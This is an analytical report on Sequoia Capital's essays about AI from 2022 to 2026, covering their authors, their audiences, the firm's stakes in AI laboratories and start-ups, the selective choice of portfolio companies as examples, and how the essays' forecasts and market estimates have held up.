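# Sequoia Capital's essays on AI: authors, investor slant and track record

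## Who writes Sequoia's AI essays and who reads them

Sequoia Capital is a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California. Don Valentine founded it in 1972, and it was an early investor in Atari and Apple. It manages $56 billion, according to Garfinkle (2025), in *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia's steward*. Since September 2022 its partners have published essays on the economics of artificial intelligence, mostly on the firm's website under the label "Perspective", which separates opinion pieces from announcements of new investments. The essays follow two lines of thought that are slightly in tension. Sonya Huang and Pat Grady argue that start-ups can build large businesses on top of AI models such as GPT and Claude. David Cahn asks whether anyone will earn enough from AI to pay for the data centres the industry is building.

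A venture capital firm raises money from institutions such as university endowments, pension funds and foundations, known as its limited partners, and uses it to buy shares in young private companies. Most of those companies return little, but a few grow enough to make up for the rest. The firm typically charges its limited partners a yearly fee of about 2% of their money and keeps about a fifth of the profit, known as carried interest. Sequoia regularly raises new money from its limited partners. Bloomberg Law's *Sequoia's New Leaders Raise About $7 Billion for Biggest Bets* (2026) reported that its latest fund for large, late-stage companies was roughly double the size of the previous one. Alfred Lin, who runs the firm jointly with Grady, said in Sourcery's *The Future According to Sequoia* that Sequoia watches how much cash it has paid back to limited partners, relative to what they put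 in, more than how much money it manages.

Essays help with this business most directly by attracting founders, and they take less effort than courting each founder in person. Founders with good prospects can choose their investors, and Sequoia competes hard for them. In 2023 three Harvard students pitched the firm on Etched, a start-up that designs AI chips, and Sequoia passed. When Etched raised money again, Grady, Huang and the firm's former leader Doug Leone boarded a plane with one of the founders, and Lin took a group of partners to the company's headquarters, as The Information reported in *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*.

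The early essays openly invite founders to contact Sequoia. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI*, which opened the series and is best known by its subtitle, "A Creative New World", closes with a "Call for Startups" and the email addresses of Huang and Grady. It also points readers to Arc, Sequoia's programme for companies at the very earliest stage. A year later, the pair ended *Generative AI's Act Two* with the same addresses and an invitation to anyone "building in the AI market". *2026: This is AGI*, published in January 2026, makes its appeal to founders in the body of the text. It asks them what work their product could now take over and how they would price it, and tells them that the ambitious version of their plans has become the realistic one. Essays meant to attract founders are unlikely to tell them to stay out of AI.

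Limited partners are the other audience with money at stake. Huang and Grady write in Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act o1* that limited partners' top question in 2024 was whether AI would destroy the cloud software companies Sequoia already owned. They initially thought it would not, but are "no longer so sure". Sequoia tells institutions in private much of what it publishes. In September 2026 Grady recorded a briefing for Boston College's investment committee, and Beliūnas (2026) describes its main points in *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing*. Grady said that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed definition) had arrived in November 2025, and he measured the opportunity against the $10 trillion to $20 trillion services market rather than the $650 billion that customers spend on software. Sequoia's essays had already presented both ideas, the first in January 2026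 and the second, without the exact figures, in October 2024.

The essays also offer terms and diagrams for a market too new to have standard ones. *Act Two* came with a map that sorted AI companies by what customers use them for. *Act o1* used the term "service-as-a-software" for companies that charge for a finished job rather than for access to software. If journalists, buyers and other investors use such a map, the companies on it gain standing in their category, and Sequoia owns shares in some of them.

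### The authors

Huang is a growth investor, meaning she mostly backs companies that already have customers and need money to expand. She worked at Goldman Sachs and in private equity before Sequoia. She writes in Sequoia Capital's *Sonya Huang* that she met the OpenAI team more than a year before ChatGPT, when OpenAI was a research laboratory without a product, and came away thinking that the method of making models larger was a discovery on the scale of fire. If one believes that, she writes, "the investing job really becomes very simple." She works with both OpenAI and Anthropic for the firm and calls herself "very AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that artificial general intelligence is coming soon. She writes that she is happier reading a technical paper than going to an industry conference. But in the summer of 2026 she told a room of founders to take her technical plan with "a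 giant grain of salt" because "I'm not technical" (Huang, *Own Your Intelligence*). Her essays are therefore best read as an investor's view of what researchers tell her.

Grady joined in 2007 and, as Garfinkle recounts, made his name with investments in the software companies Snowflake, Zoom and Okta. He later backed Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and OpenEvidence, which makes them for doctors. On November 4, 2025, Roelof Botha, who had led Sequoia since 2017, announced that he was stepping down in favour of Grady and Lin. Accounts of the reason differ. A person close to the decision told Garfinkle that the two men were ready to take over. Clark (2025), in *Sequoia Capital shakes things up with leadership change*, reported that some partners had concerns about Botha's leadership, and that the new pair planned to deepen the firm's focus on AI. Grady was leading the firm with Lin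 when *2026: This is AGI*, which he co-wrote, came out two months later, so it is hard to treat the essay as a junior partner's personal view.

Cahn came from Coatue, another technology investor, where he had been a general partner and chief operating officer of the venture business. He was 27 when he moved in February 2023, and Grady called him "a force of nature", according to Axios' *David Cahn leaves Coatue for Sequoia Capital* (2023). He is the group's sceptic only on the cost of data centres. He invests in AI start-ups and has led deals in Clay, Juicebox and Sesame, according to 20VC's *Sequoia Partner, David Cahn* (2025). The motto on his staff page, Sequoia Capital's *David Cahn*, begins "My job is to believe when others don't".

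Other partners write occasionally. Konstantine Buhler compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, most fully in *The Cognitive Revolution*. He and Dean Meyer wrote "America's Open-Model Paradox", and Stephanie Zhan recorded a video on "The Coming ASI (artificial superintelligence) Era". Both were on Sequoia Capital's home page in August 2026.

Huang and Grady have also shared bylines with language models. A postscript to "A Creative New World" credits OpenAI's GPT-3 with writing whole sentences and paragraphs, suggesting uses for generative AI, and curing writer's block. GPT-4 was the third author of *Act Two*, but Huang and Grady didn't explain what it contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the essay the two of them wrote. Sequoia's newsletter later published an essay for founders of AI and robotics companies together with the prompt to Claude that had produced it, as an excerpt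 in Reletter's *Inference by Sequoia Capital* shows.

### The essays and where they appear

The table lists the main essays. Each of Cahn's dollar figures is an estimate of how much customers must eventually pay to justify one year of spending on AI data centres. He gives the dates of these estimates in Cahn (2026), *AI's $1.5T Question*. Sequoia Capital's *Own Your Intelligence* grew out of the talk to founders in which Huang said he lacked technical knowledge.

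| Date | Essay | Author | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | "A Creative New World" | Huang and Grady, with GPT-3 | Generative AI could create trillions of dollars of value by making knowledge and creative workers at least 10% more efficient |
| September 2023 | "AI's $200B Question" | Cahn | A year of spending on AI data centres needs $200 billion in customer revenue to pay off |
| September 2023 | "Act Two" | Huang and Grady, with GPT-4 | People want AI products but soon stop using them, so start-ups must prove their value |
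| June 2024 | "AI's $600B Question" | Cahn | The required revenue has tripled |
| October 2024 | "Act o1" | Huang and Grady | Models that reason before they answer let start-ups sell finished work |
| December 2024 | "AI in 2025" | Cahn | The industry's building blocks are in place |
| December 2025 | "A Tale of Two AIs" | Cahn | Use of AI products will grow while data centres run late |
| January 2026 | "2026: This is AGI" | Grady and Huang | AI agents that work alone for long stretches already amount to AGI, which the authors define as "the ability to figure things out" |
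| July 2026 | "AI's $1.5T Question" | Cahn, on his own Substack | The required revenue has reached $1.5 trillion |
| August 2026 | "Own Your Intelligence" | Huang | Companies can now gain by training their own models for parts of their products |
| September 2026 | "The Cognitive Revolution" | Buhler | Machines will take over most thinking work, as engines took over most physical work, only faster |

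Cahn's July 2026 instalment breaks the pattern because he published it under his own name on Substack, a newsletter platform. In early September 2026, Sequoia's page for the series, headed *AI's $600B Question*, still listed six of his essays but omitted both the July instalment and the $840 billion estimate that he dates to June 2025. He still works at Sequoia, whose website listed him on the growth team that month, and he signs the Substack as a partner at the firm. But anyone who follows only the firm's website would see an estimate that is two years old and less than half the current one, while the optimistic essays from the same summer were on the home page.

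### The readers

There seem to be no public readership figures for Sequoia's AI essays and related newsletters, only several kinds of indirect evidence. Reletter, a database of newsletters, shows no subscriber count in its entries for *David Cahn's Substack* or Inference, the newsletter Sequoia built from its podcast. Newsletterly's *Inference by Sequoia* lists that newsletter as inactive.

Trade publications and podcasts pick the essays up quickly. Machine Learning Times ran *Generative AI's Act o1* (2024) under its own banner, and the Marketing AI Institute called it "a major analysis" and explained it to marketers. *Sequoia Capital's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang on Generative AI* is an interview about the 2022 essay on NVIDIA's own podcast, and the chipmaker had good reason to welcome two investors who expected a boom in the use of its chips. Cahn has discussed data centres and the circular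 deals between AI companies on 20VC, a podcast about venture capital, and explained on the Big Technology Podcast how much the industry must earn to pay back its investments. This coverage shows that the essays get attention, but most of it repeats them or lets their authors restate them, and very little of it checks their numbers. A financial analyst or an academic who used Cahn's method and got a different answer would tell us more about the value of the work than another interview.

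Cahn claims some influence. He writes in *AI's $1.5T Question* that very few people were discussing the matter when he first published his estimate, and that the market now argues incessantly about the "AI ROI Debate" (ROI is return on investment). He was certainly early, but by his own arithmetic the sum at issue grew more than sevenfold in under three years, and spending on that scale would have started an argument without him. In *Act Two*, Huang and Grady likewise counted among their successes that the market had kept the name "generative AI". The term was in circulation before their first essay, so they may have helped spread it but did not coin it.

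Sequoia's events give a better idea of who is listening. The firm holds a yearly conference in San Francisco called AI Ascent. The third, in May 2025, drew more than 100 founders and researchers, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025). The fourth, on April 20, 2026, drew more than 150, and Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Boris Cherny of Anthropic among them. The partners try out or repeat the ideas in their essays at the conference. Huang declared 2026 the year of agents there, three months after the essay with that message, and Buhler presented his comparison with the Industrial Revolution more than four months before he published it. The partners also present their ideas at smaller meetings. Huang gave the talk behind "Own Your Intelligence" to about 80 founders of Sequoia portfolio companies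 and other AI leaders, and told them that the morning was "half rallying call and half technical how-to".

Sequoia also launched a podcast, *Training Data*, in 2024. Huang, Grady and other partners host it and interview people its feed describes as "leading AI builders and researchers". The guest list, like that of AI Ascent, proves that Sequoia has access to the people who build AI systems, but not that those people change their plans because of an essay. They may just as well influence the essays. At the end of *2026: This is AGI*, Grady and Huang thank ten people for reviewing drafts, among them Noam Brown of OpenAI, Sholto Douglas and Ben Mann of Anthropic, and Harrison Chase, whose company LangChain is a Sequoia investment. When the essays agree with what the laboratories believe, the most likely explanation is that the authors asked people who work there.

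## What Sequoia owns and how it shows in the essays

Sequoia had owned shares in OpenAI since 2021 and was about to buy shares in Anthropic when Noam Brown of OpenAI and two Anthropic employees reviewed a draft of *2026: This is AGI*. An essay that raises readers' expectations of AI can help Sequoia's companies win customers or sell shares at a higher price. That doesn't make the essays wrong, but a reader who knows what the firm owns can check whether ownership affects which companies the essays praise.

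### Stakes in rival laboratories

Sequoia first backed OpenAI in 2021 and invested in several of its later rounds, according to Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). The Information reported in 2024 that Sequoia had bought some of its OpenAI shares from existing shareholders when the company was valued at $20 billion. That year, Sequoia also joined a $6 billion round for Elon Musk's xAI. It lists Safe Superintelligence, the lab that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, among its investments. In 2026 it added Ineffable Intelligence and Standard Intelligence, two young companies trying to reach general intelligence by methods the big labs have not pursued.

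Anthropic was a late addition to Sequoia's portfolio. On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) named Sequoia among the significant investors in a $30 billion round that valued the company at $380 billion. On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced that Sequoia, Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks had led the next round, a $65 billion investment at a valuation of $965 billion.

Sequoia broke a venture capital custom by owning stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Venture firms traditionally avoided backing direct competitors, to protect the flow of information and avoid conflicts of interest, as The Next Web's *Sequoia's big bet on Anthropic* (2026) explains. An investor in a private company often sees its accounts and plans and may sit on its board, so a founder has good reason not to want that investor advising a rival. Sequoia used to take the custom seriously. In 2020 it ended its investment in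 the payments company Finix because Finix competed too closely with Stripe, one of Sequoia's most valuable holdings. It gave up its shares and the $21 million it had paid for them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI backer Sequoia Capital in talks to join Anthropic's proposed $25B megaround* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified in Musk's lawsuit against him and the company that investors in OpenAI's 2024 round could back competitors. But those with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information could lose that access if they did, a protection he called "industry standard", SiliconANGLE reported. There seems to be no public account of whether Sequoia had such access or lost it.

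An anonymous source told the Financial Times that Sequoia expected OpenAI and Anthropic to serve different parts of the market, so it made little sense to back only one. The sums involved probably mattered too, because AI laboratories now need so much money that they draw on some of the same investors. Bloomberg reported that Altimeter, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, was joining the same Anthropic round.

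Because Sequoia has invested in competing AI laboratories, it has less reason to favor one of them in its essays than a firm that had invested only in OpenAI. But it has a strong reason to want investors to value the whole field highly. Its partners may therefore be fairly reliable when they compare laboratories, and less reliable when they predict how large the AI market will be.

Sequoia's stake in Anthropic appears not to be public, though figures are available for some other investors. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $93.5 billion, and the company ended its first week of trading worth $1.6 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. At the listing price, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of the stock, and Bessemer held about $10 billion. In the May round, Sequoia, three other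 leads, six co-leads and a long list of other investors together paid $65 billion for less than 7% of the company, which puts a rough limit on what Sequoia bought then.

Sequoia's shares in Anthropic give it little control, so its interest in the company is almost entirely in the value of those shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a special class of stock that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

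In August 2026 Sequoia also committed $10 billion to AI and "reindustrialization", which covers manufacturing, defence, robotics and energy. This is the largest commitment in the firm's history, according to *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and 'reindustrialization'* (Dina, 2026).

### Portfolio companies in the essays

In *2026: This is AGI*, Grady and Huang write that readers will soon be able to "hire" an AI agent, and list examples by profession. Harvey's agents work as junior lawyers, XBOW looks for security holes by attacking a customer's systems, and Juicebox recruits staff. The others are OpenEvidence in medicine, Traversal in keeping software running, Day AI in sales, Harmonic in mathematics and Ricursive in chip design. Sequoia's website lists all eight start-ups among the firm's companies. In the site's sequence of articles, the investment announcements for seven of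 them come before the essay. There is no announcement for Harmonic, so the site doesn't show when Sequoia invested.

This could hardly happen by chance. Even on the generous assumption that Sequoia had backed half of the plausible candidates in each of the eight fields, someone choosing without regard to ownership would have only a 1 in 256 chance of picking eight Sequoia companies. Grady and Huang also favor Sequoia's companies in the rest of the essay. They praise the AI coding company Factory, which Sequoia backs, and their long worked example is about recruiting, which is Juicebox's business.

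The table extends the count to two earlier essays. It covers the AI start-ups named in the text, including the laboratories, but excludes the market map in "Act Two" and large companies such as Google. The third column counts a holding only if the website or press reports show that it predates the essay, so the figures may be slightly too low.

| Essay | AI start-ups named | Held at publication | On Sequoia's list, but dated later or undated |
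|---|---|---|---|
| "Act Two" (September 2023) | 19 | At least 5: OpenAI, Harvey, Glean, Hugging Face, Replicate | LangChain, ElevenLabs |
| "AI in 2025" (December 2024) | 11 | At least 4: OpenAI, xAI, Harvey, Glean | OpenEvidence, Anthropic |
| "2026: This is AGI" (January 2026) | 14 | At least 11: OpenAI, xAI, LangChain, Factory and seven of the eight "hires" | Harmonic, Anthropic |

The two earlier essays are much less lopsided. An active AI investor would naturally own stakes in a quarter or a third of the start-ups people were talking about, and in "Act Two" Huang and Grady also praise Midjourney, Character and Perplexity, which do not appear to have been Sequoia companies. But they name four companies as models of the move from novelty apps to products that solve a whole problem, and two of them, Harvey and Glean, were Sequoia companies.

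Sequoia's holdings also show in what the essays criticise. In "Act Two", Huang and Grady say that many companies lack a lasting advantage or soon lose their users, but they name no Sequoia portfolio company among them. In *AI in 2025*, Cahn names Inflection, Adept and Character as companies that had dropped out of the race to build the largest models. None of them appears to have been a Sequoia investment. He credits OpenAI and xAI, which were Sequoia investments, with the best brand and the fastest data centre construction respectively.

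None of the three essays discloses in its text any stake Sequoia holds. The omission is oddest in "AI in 2025", where Cahn points out that the big technology companies "own significant equity stakes in the big model companies" but doesn't mention that Sequoia owned shares in two of the five contenders he was ranking.

Anthropic is a special case because of the dates. *2026: This is AGI* appeared on January 14, 2026, and credits "Claude Code and other coding agents" with crossing a threshold in the preceding weeks. Four days later the Financial Times reported that Sequoia was about to invest in Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. Grady was running the firm with Lin by then, and it is hard to believe that he didn't know about a deal of that size. But the praise was reasonable, given how much customers were spending on Claude Code. Anthropic reported in February that the product's run-rate revenue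 (current revenue scaled to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of January. Sequoia could not easily have disclosed a private negotiation, but it could have added a note to the essay once the deal was public.

The title of Huang's guide, *Own Your Intelligence*, is also a sales pitch for Fireworks, a company Sequoia Capital first backed in 2022. On Huang's staff page, Sequoia describes Fireworks as the leading "own your intelligence" platform because it lets companies build and own their models rather than rent them from AI labs. A founder who takes Huang's advice to train a model needs a supplier like Fireworks, but would also buy less from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Huang handles Sequoia's investments in both. Her advice is hard to explain as simple promotion of the portfolio, since it helps one Sequoia company at the expense of two larger ones.

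### How much the counts prove

The counts are good evidence of selection. Grady and Huang drew their examples of AI workers from companies Sequoia had invested in, so the list misleads a reader who takes it as a survey of the best products. But the counts can't show that Grady and Huang were insincere, because Sequoia buys shares in companies its partners believe in, and they would believe in those companies even if they never wrote to promote an investment. Nor do the counts show that the claims are false, since Harvey may be the best AI product for lawyers even though Sequoia owns part of it.

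Grady and Huang don't share the inside knowledge that could justify using companies Sequoia has invested in as examples. Investors see revenue, customer losses and failed projects that outsiders never see, and examples drawn from that experience could be better than ones taken from the news. But Grady and Huang write that XBOW "functions as a pen-tester", a hired attacker, without saying how often it succeeds. They also know much less about their companies' rivals, so their inside knowledge is little help in choosing the best product in a field.

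Sequoia can also reply that it doesn't hide these investments, since it publishes a page for each company. Founders considering raising money from the firm probably know the portfolio already. But a reader of *2026: This is AGI* would have to look up eight names to learn that Sequoia has invested in all of them, and most won't. The company pages are even less useful to people who read an essay elsewhere, as readers of Machine Learning Times did with "Act o1". A sentence at the end of each essay disclosing the investments would easily solve the problem, and its absence is the fairest complaint about the essays.

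In September 2022 Sequoia published a long, admiring profile on its website of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange in its portfolio. It removed the profile that November as FTX collapsed. The site still has a page for FTX among Sequoia's companies.

### Whose interests Cahn's scepticism serves

Cahn's doubts about spending on data centres were mostly compatible with Sequoia's interests when he first raised them. In Sequoia Capital's "AI in 2025" he writes that start-ups are mainly buyers of computing power, and so "benefit from overbuilding". If the technology giants build too many data centres, the price of computing falls. The giants and their lenders take the loss, and a company such as Harvey pays less to run its product. He describes this as, in effect, a subsidy from Big Tech to everyone else in AI. He can therefore doubt that the data centres will pay for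 themselves and still encourage people to start AI companies, and he ends the essay by inviting founders to email him.

The argument suits Sequoia less well in 2026, because the firm now owns more of the companies that would lose money. Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. It has also announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts of computing capacity. If customers buy less than expected, such commitments could leave Anthropic paying for computing it cannot use. Cheaper computing would help it only on capacity it has not yet contracted to buy.

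Sequoia also owns stakes in companies that sell computing. It backed xAI, which built the giant Colossus data centre, and is one of the biggest investors in SpaceX, which now supplies Anthropic with computing from Colossus. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026, a record until Anthropic's listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Etched, which Sequoia backed in 2026, sells systems for running AI models and would lose sales if data centres stopped buying. Part of the new $10 billion is meant for energy and manufacturing, where some of the demand also depends on the data-centre building boom.

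So if Cahn's warning proves right, Sequoia's application companies should still get cheap computing, but several of the firm's largest investments could lose value. His $1.5 trillion estimate of July 2026 is harder to dismiss as self-interested than his $200 billion estimate of 2023. The later estimate may also have been more awkward for Sequoia to publish, which would explain why it appeared on his own Substack, but that is only a guess.

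## The case for AI start-ups: Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, Huang and Grady expected start-ups to use foundation models, the general-purpose models that a few laboratories train, to sell mostly help with first drafts. By 2026, they expected the product to be something close to an employee.

### "A Creative New World"

Sequoia Capital published the first essay, "A Creative New World", on September 19, 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Huang and Grady wrote that earlier AI was good at analysing things and that machines were now starting to create them. Between 2015 and 2020, laboratories had increased the computing used to train AI models about a millionfold. Costs were falling, and outside developers were gaining access to the models. Huang and Grady concluded that the opportunity lay in the application layer, meaning companies that sell products built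 on the models. They expected "killer apps" to follow, as they had followed the iPhone.

Huang and Grady's evidence was a graph of models overtaking people on standard tests, a map of start-ups, and GitHub Copilot, which was writing nearly 40% of the code in projects where programmers had installed it. This was decent evidence that the technology worked, but not of who would make money from it. For that, they relied on the iPhone comparison. They correctly predicted a hit but expected it to come from a different sort of company. ChatGPT, which came out soon afterwards and reached 100 million monthly users in about six weeks, was made by the same company that had made the model it ran on.

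The authors showed no calculation for the essay's best-known claim, that making workers at least 10% more efficient could create trillions of dollars of value. Roughly, if a billion people earning $20,000 a year each got 10% more done, the extra work would be worth $2 trillion. The 10% figure was probably too low for single tasks, since a year later Huang and Grady cited a 55% gain for programmers using Copilot, but it looks high for whole economies. A University of Pennsylvania forecast from September 2025, reproduced by MIT Sloan (2026), puts AI's contribution to productivity at 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. That forecast covers many jobs in which AI can do little, and it predates the AI agents of 2026, so it doesn't refute the essay. Even if AI does create trillions of dollars of value, competition could pass most of it to customers instead of start-ups.

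Huang and Grady also thought usage would protect the leading products. A popular product would collect data on what its users accept and reject, use it to improve its model, and so attract more users. They retracted most of this within a year.

The easiest part of the essay to check is its chart of what models would be able to do with writing, code, images and video in 2023, 2025 and 2030, although the authors warned that everything from 2025 on was "just a guess". The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) summed up the 2030 forecast as AI largely replacing or comprehensively complementing human labour in code, language and images. That version can hardly fail, because AI that complements human labour would also satisfy it. The authors later summarised their expectations more specifically, saying they had expected to wait nearly a decade for code as good as an intern's,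 Hollywood-quality video, and speech that didn't sound mechanical.

Huang and Grady were far too cautious about code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, gives 2024 and 2025 as the years when tools began to work on a full codebase without moment-to-moment direction. By late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is well beyond intern level.

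Video has also moved faster than they expected. In 2022 they imagined that going "from text to Pixar film" was several decades away. *There is no god tier video model but there is something better*, from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), describes OpenAI producing a $30 million animated feature with 30 people in nine months. That is still some way from typing a sentence and getting a film, but much closer than the 2022 essay suggested.

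Writing is harder to judge, because how well models do depends on length. More than 86,000 people took a New York Times quiz comparing short AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's, according to SmarterX. But a researcher who had just finished an AI textbook found models "genuinely horrible at long-form technical writing" when asked for a whole chapter (Interconnects, *I wrote an AI textbook*).

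### "Act Two" and the problem of keeping users

Huang and Grady deserve credit for publicly grading their own forecasts after one year, which investors rarely do. "Act Two" lists five mistakes, two of which reflected well on AI. The technology had improved faster than they expected, and demand was so strong that many start-ups were short of Nvidia's chips rather than customers.

The other three were bad news for the companies Huang and Grady wanted to fund. The most successful products came from companies that trained their own models. Google, Adobe and other established firms had responded quickly, leaving many markets with "more competition than opportunity". A start-up's data gave it little protection, because the next foundation model might wipe out the advantage. Huang and Grady now thought a product kept its customers by fitting into their work or connecting them to other users.

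Huang and Grady also published some unflattering usage figures. One month after people started using an AI app on their phones, 42% were still using it, compared with 63% for established apps. Daily users divided by monthly users shows how often people come back. The median AI app scored 14%, meaning its typical user opened it about four days a month. Some of the best consumer companies scored 60% to 65%, or 18 to 20 days, and WhatsApp scored 85%. They concluded that AI companies could easily attract people but had not yet given most of them a reason to stay.

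These figures are the most useful evidence in any of the essays, because other people can repeat the measurement and because they count against the authors' own case. But the comparison of daily use is unfair to AI, because it sets the median new AI app against some of the most habit-forming products. The median ordinary app would also compare poorly with WhatsApp.

Usage has clearly improved since, though there seems to be no public like-for-like update of the 14% figure. In May 2025 Huang told Sequoia Capital's AI Ascent conference that retention had improved and that coding had reached "screaming product-market fit". The updated text of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that weekly users of Claude Code doubled between January 1 and mid-February 2026. In *Services*, published in early 2026, Sequoia's Julien Bek writes that software engineering accounts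 for over half of AI tool use across professions, while every other category has a single-digit share.

Daily visits are also becoming a worse measure of value. Someone who hands an agent a long job on Monday and collects the result on Wednesday may get more from it than someone who chats with it every day.

### Selling work instead of software

By June 2024 Grady had a different idea. He told a conference that founders should "find the services industry and AI-enable it" instead of looking for a software company and building an AI version of it, according to Newcomer's *Lessons from Past Technology Waves*. He and Huang explained why this was becoming possible in "Act o1", which Sequoia Capital published on October 9, 2024.

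OpenAI's new model, o1, used extra computing to reason before it answered, and it did better the more computing it was given. Huang and Grady compared it with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by simulating possible continuations and choosing the one with the best expected result. A program can only do this if it can score its options. In Go it can play the game to the end and see who wins, and with code it can run tests, but it has no comparable way to score the first draft of an essay. This is the best technical argument in the series. It fits Bek's usage figures, in which programming dominates, and the trouble models still have with long pieces of writing.

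The commercial half of "Act o1" argues that start-ups can charge for each finished job, whereas software companies usually charge by the number of employees who use the product. Sierra, for example, sells AI that answers customers' questions and charges for each problem the AI resolves. Huang and Grady put the opportunity in cloud software at $350 billion and described the market for services as "measured in the trillions".

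Sequoia's partners have since given several estimates of that market's size. In Sequoia's *The $10 Trillion AI Revolution*, Konstantine Buhler supports his comparison with the Industrial Revolution by noting that 67 years passed between the first steam engine and the first factory system, but only 17 between the first graphics chip and the first "AI factory". This analogy doesn't establish the size of the market. Timewell describes a more concrete method, in which Sequoia multiplied the number of American workers in an occupation by their median pay. The resulting wage bill includes a nurse's whole salary, although the products named for nursing handle patient interactions and medical records.

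Bek's version is more practical. He distinguishes "intelligence", which means following rules, however complex, from "judgement", which takes experience. He advises founders to start with rule-based work that companies already outsource. The customer then only has to change supplier, not reorganise its staff. He also claims that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software.

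Beliūnas reports that Grady's briefing to Boston College compared $10 trillion to $20 trillion of services with $650 billion of software. That is $15 to $31 of services per dollar of software, so Bek and Grady can't be measuring the same thing. Bek's figures for ten sectors total roughly $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. He calls his list illustrative, and some of the figures cover only the United States, but the total includes management consulting, which he says is mostly judgement. He also describes both insurance brokerage and recruitment as the largest market on the list, though consulting is larger than either. *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity* (Garg and Gupta, 2025), from a rival firm, gives less than half of Grady's lower figure, and none of these numbers is solid enough to base an investment on.

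A bigger problem is that customers buy AI because it costs less than people. TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026) gives Bek's example of Sierra, which charges $5 to resolve a request that would cost $20 with a human agent. At that discount, replacing every service in Grady's market would bring in $2.5 trillion to $5 trillion. Beliūnas (2026) gives a much lower figure, with companies spending three cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. At that rate, the market would shrink to $300 billion to $600 billion, less than the software market Grady wanted investors to look beyond.

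Huang and Grady point out in "Act o1" that lower prices can increase demand. Companies seldom hire experts to attack their systems and look for weaknesses because it is expensive, and they might do it continuously if it were cheap. But if the price falls to a quarter, customers must buy four times as much to keep revenue the same, which is unlikely for services such as preparing tax returns.

So far the application companies have shown that they can grow quickly. Cursor, Lovable, StackBlitz and Emergent each passed $10 million in yearly recurring revenue within 18 months, according to TrueBridge Capital's *AI moves from experimentation to execution*, and Grady's briefing featured an AI company that went from nothing to $100 million in seven days. But a company that gains revenue in a week can lose it nearly as fast. "Act o1" also set a higher bar, predicting about 20 application companies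 with more than $1 billion in revenue. Grady said in the briefing that the valuations of seven start-ups in recent Sequoia deals rose about 31-fold on average within a month, but investors set those valuations, so they don't show whether customers are buying finished work.

### Competition from the model makers

Huang and Grady's worst call in "Act o1" was about the laboratories. They thought researchers had no desire to learn the details of every profession, and that it was "economically rational for them to stop at the API", which lets other companies' software use a model. Seven months later Anthropic released Claude Code, so a model maker now has one of the clearest successes in selling AI that does the work. Anthropic followed it with Claude Cowork in January 2026, and in September Grady told Boston College about the laboratories' consulting arms, which compete directly with application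 start-ups. "Act o1" also warned that investors in models were too easily "wowed by science", but Sequoia itself invested in Anthropic sixteen months after the essay.

Bek thinks founders are right to worry that the next version of Claude will turn their product into a feature. He advises them to sell the result, because every improvement in the models then makes their service cheaper to provide. But the same improvements make every competitor's service cheaper to provide too, including Anthropic's own. A start-up can keep the savings only if its customers find it hard to leave, yet Bek recommends outsourced work because customers can easily change supplier.

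In *Own Your Intelligence*, Huang answers that start-ups should train models for parts of their products. She argues that freely downloadable models have improved so much that a company can start with one close to the best available and tune it with its own data. This partly revives the 2022 idea that data protects a product. Her best example is Harvey, which turned legal work into more than 1,200 test tasks and has a research team of only seven people. She says tuned open models can beat the leading ones in specific fields, but she gives no scores, and several of the companies she relies on sell tools for this kind of training. Comparing the models on Harvey's legal tasks, with the cost of each included, would have been much more convincing.

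An independent legal test suggests that specialist AI products may have only a small lead over general ones. In a comparison of AI tools and lawyers at drafting legal research reports, the lawyers scored 69%, ChatGPT 74%, and the best specialist product 78% (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT was the most accurate on many types of question. The study left out some of the best-known legal products, so it isn't conclusive. The four-point lead may still make a specialist product worth paying for when a mistake could lose a case.

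Grady advised founders at Sequoia Capital's conference in April 2026 to exploit the gap between what models can do and what the largest companies use them for. This is probably the best opportunity for start-ups, since someone has to do the tedious work of fitting AI into a hospital or an insurer. But the AI laboratories' consulting arms are pursuing the same opportunity.

### "2026: This is AGI"

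In *2026: This is AGI*, Grady and Huang define AGI as "the ability to figure things out". They say this is an investor's definition and won't settle any philosophical debates. An AI that meets it has knowledge from its training, can reason about that knowledge, and can keep trying until it reaches an answer. The last ability was new, and belongs to what they call long-horizon agents, which work on one task for a long time and correct their own mistakes. Grady later dated the change to November 2025, when Claude Code and the model Opus 4.5 showed that agents could complete long, complex work.

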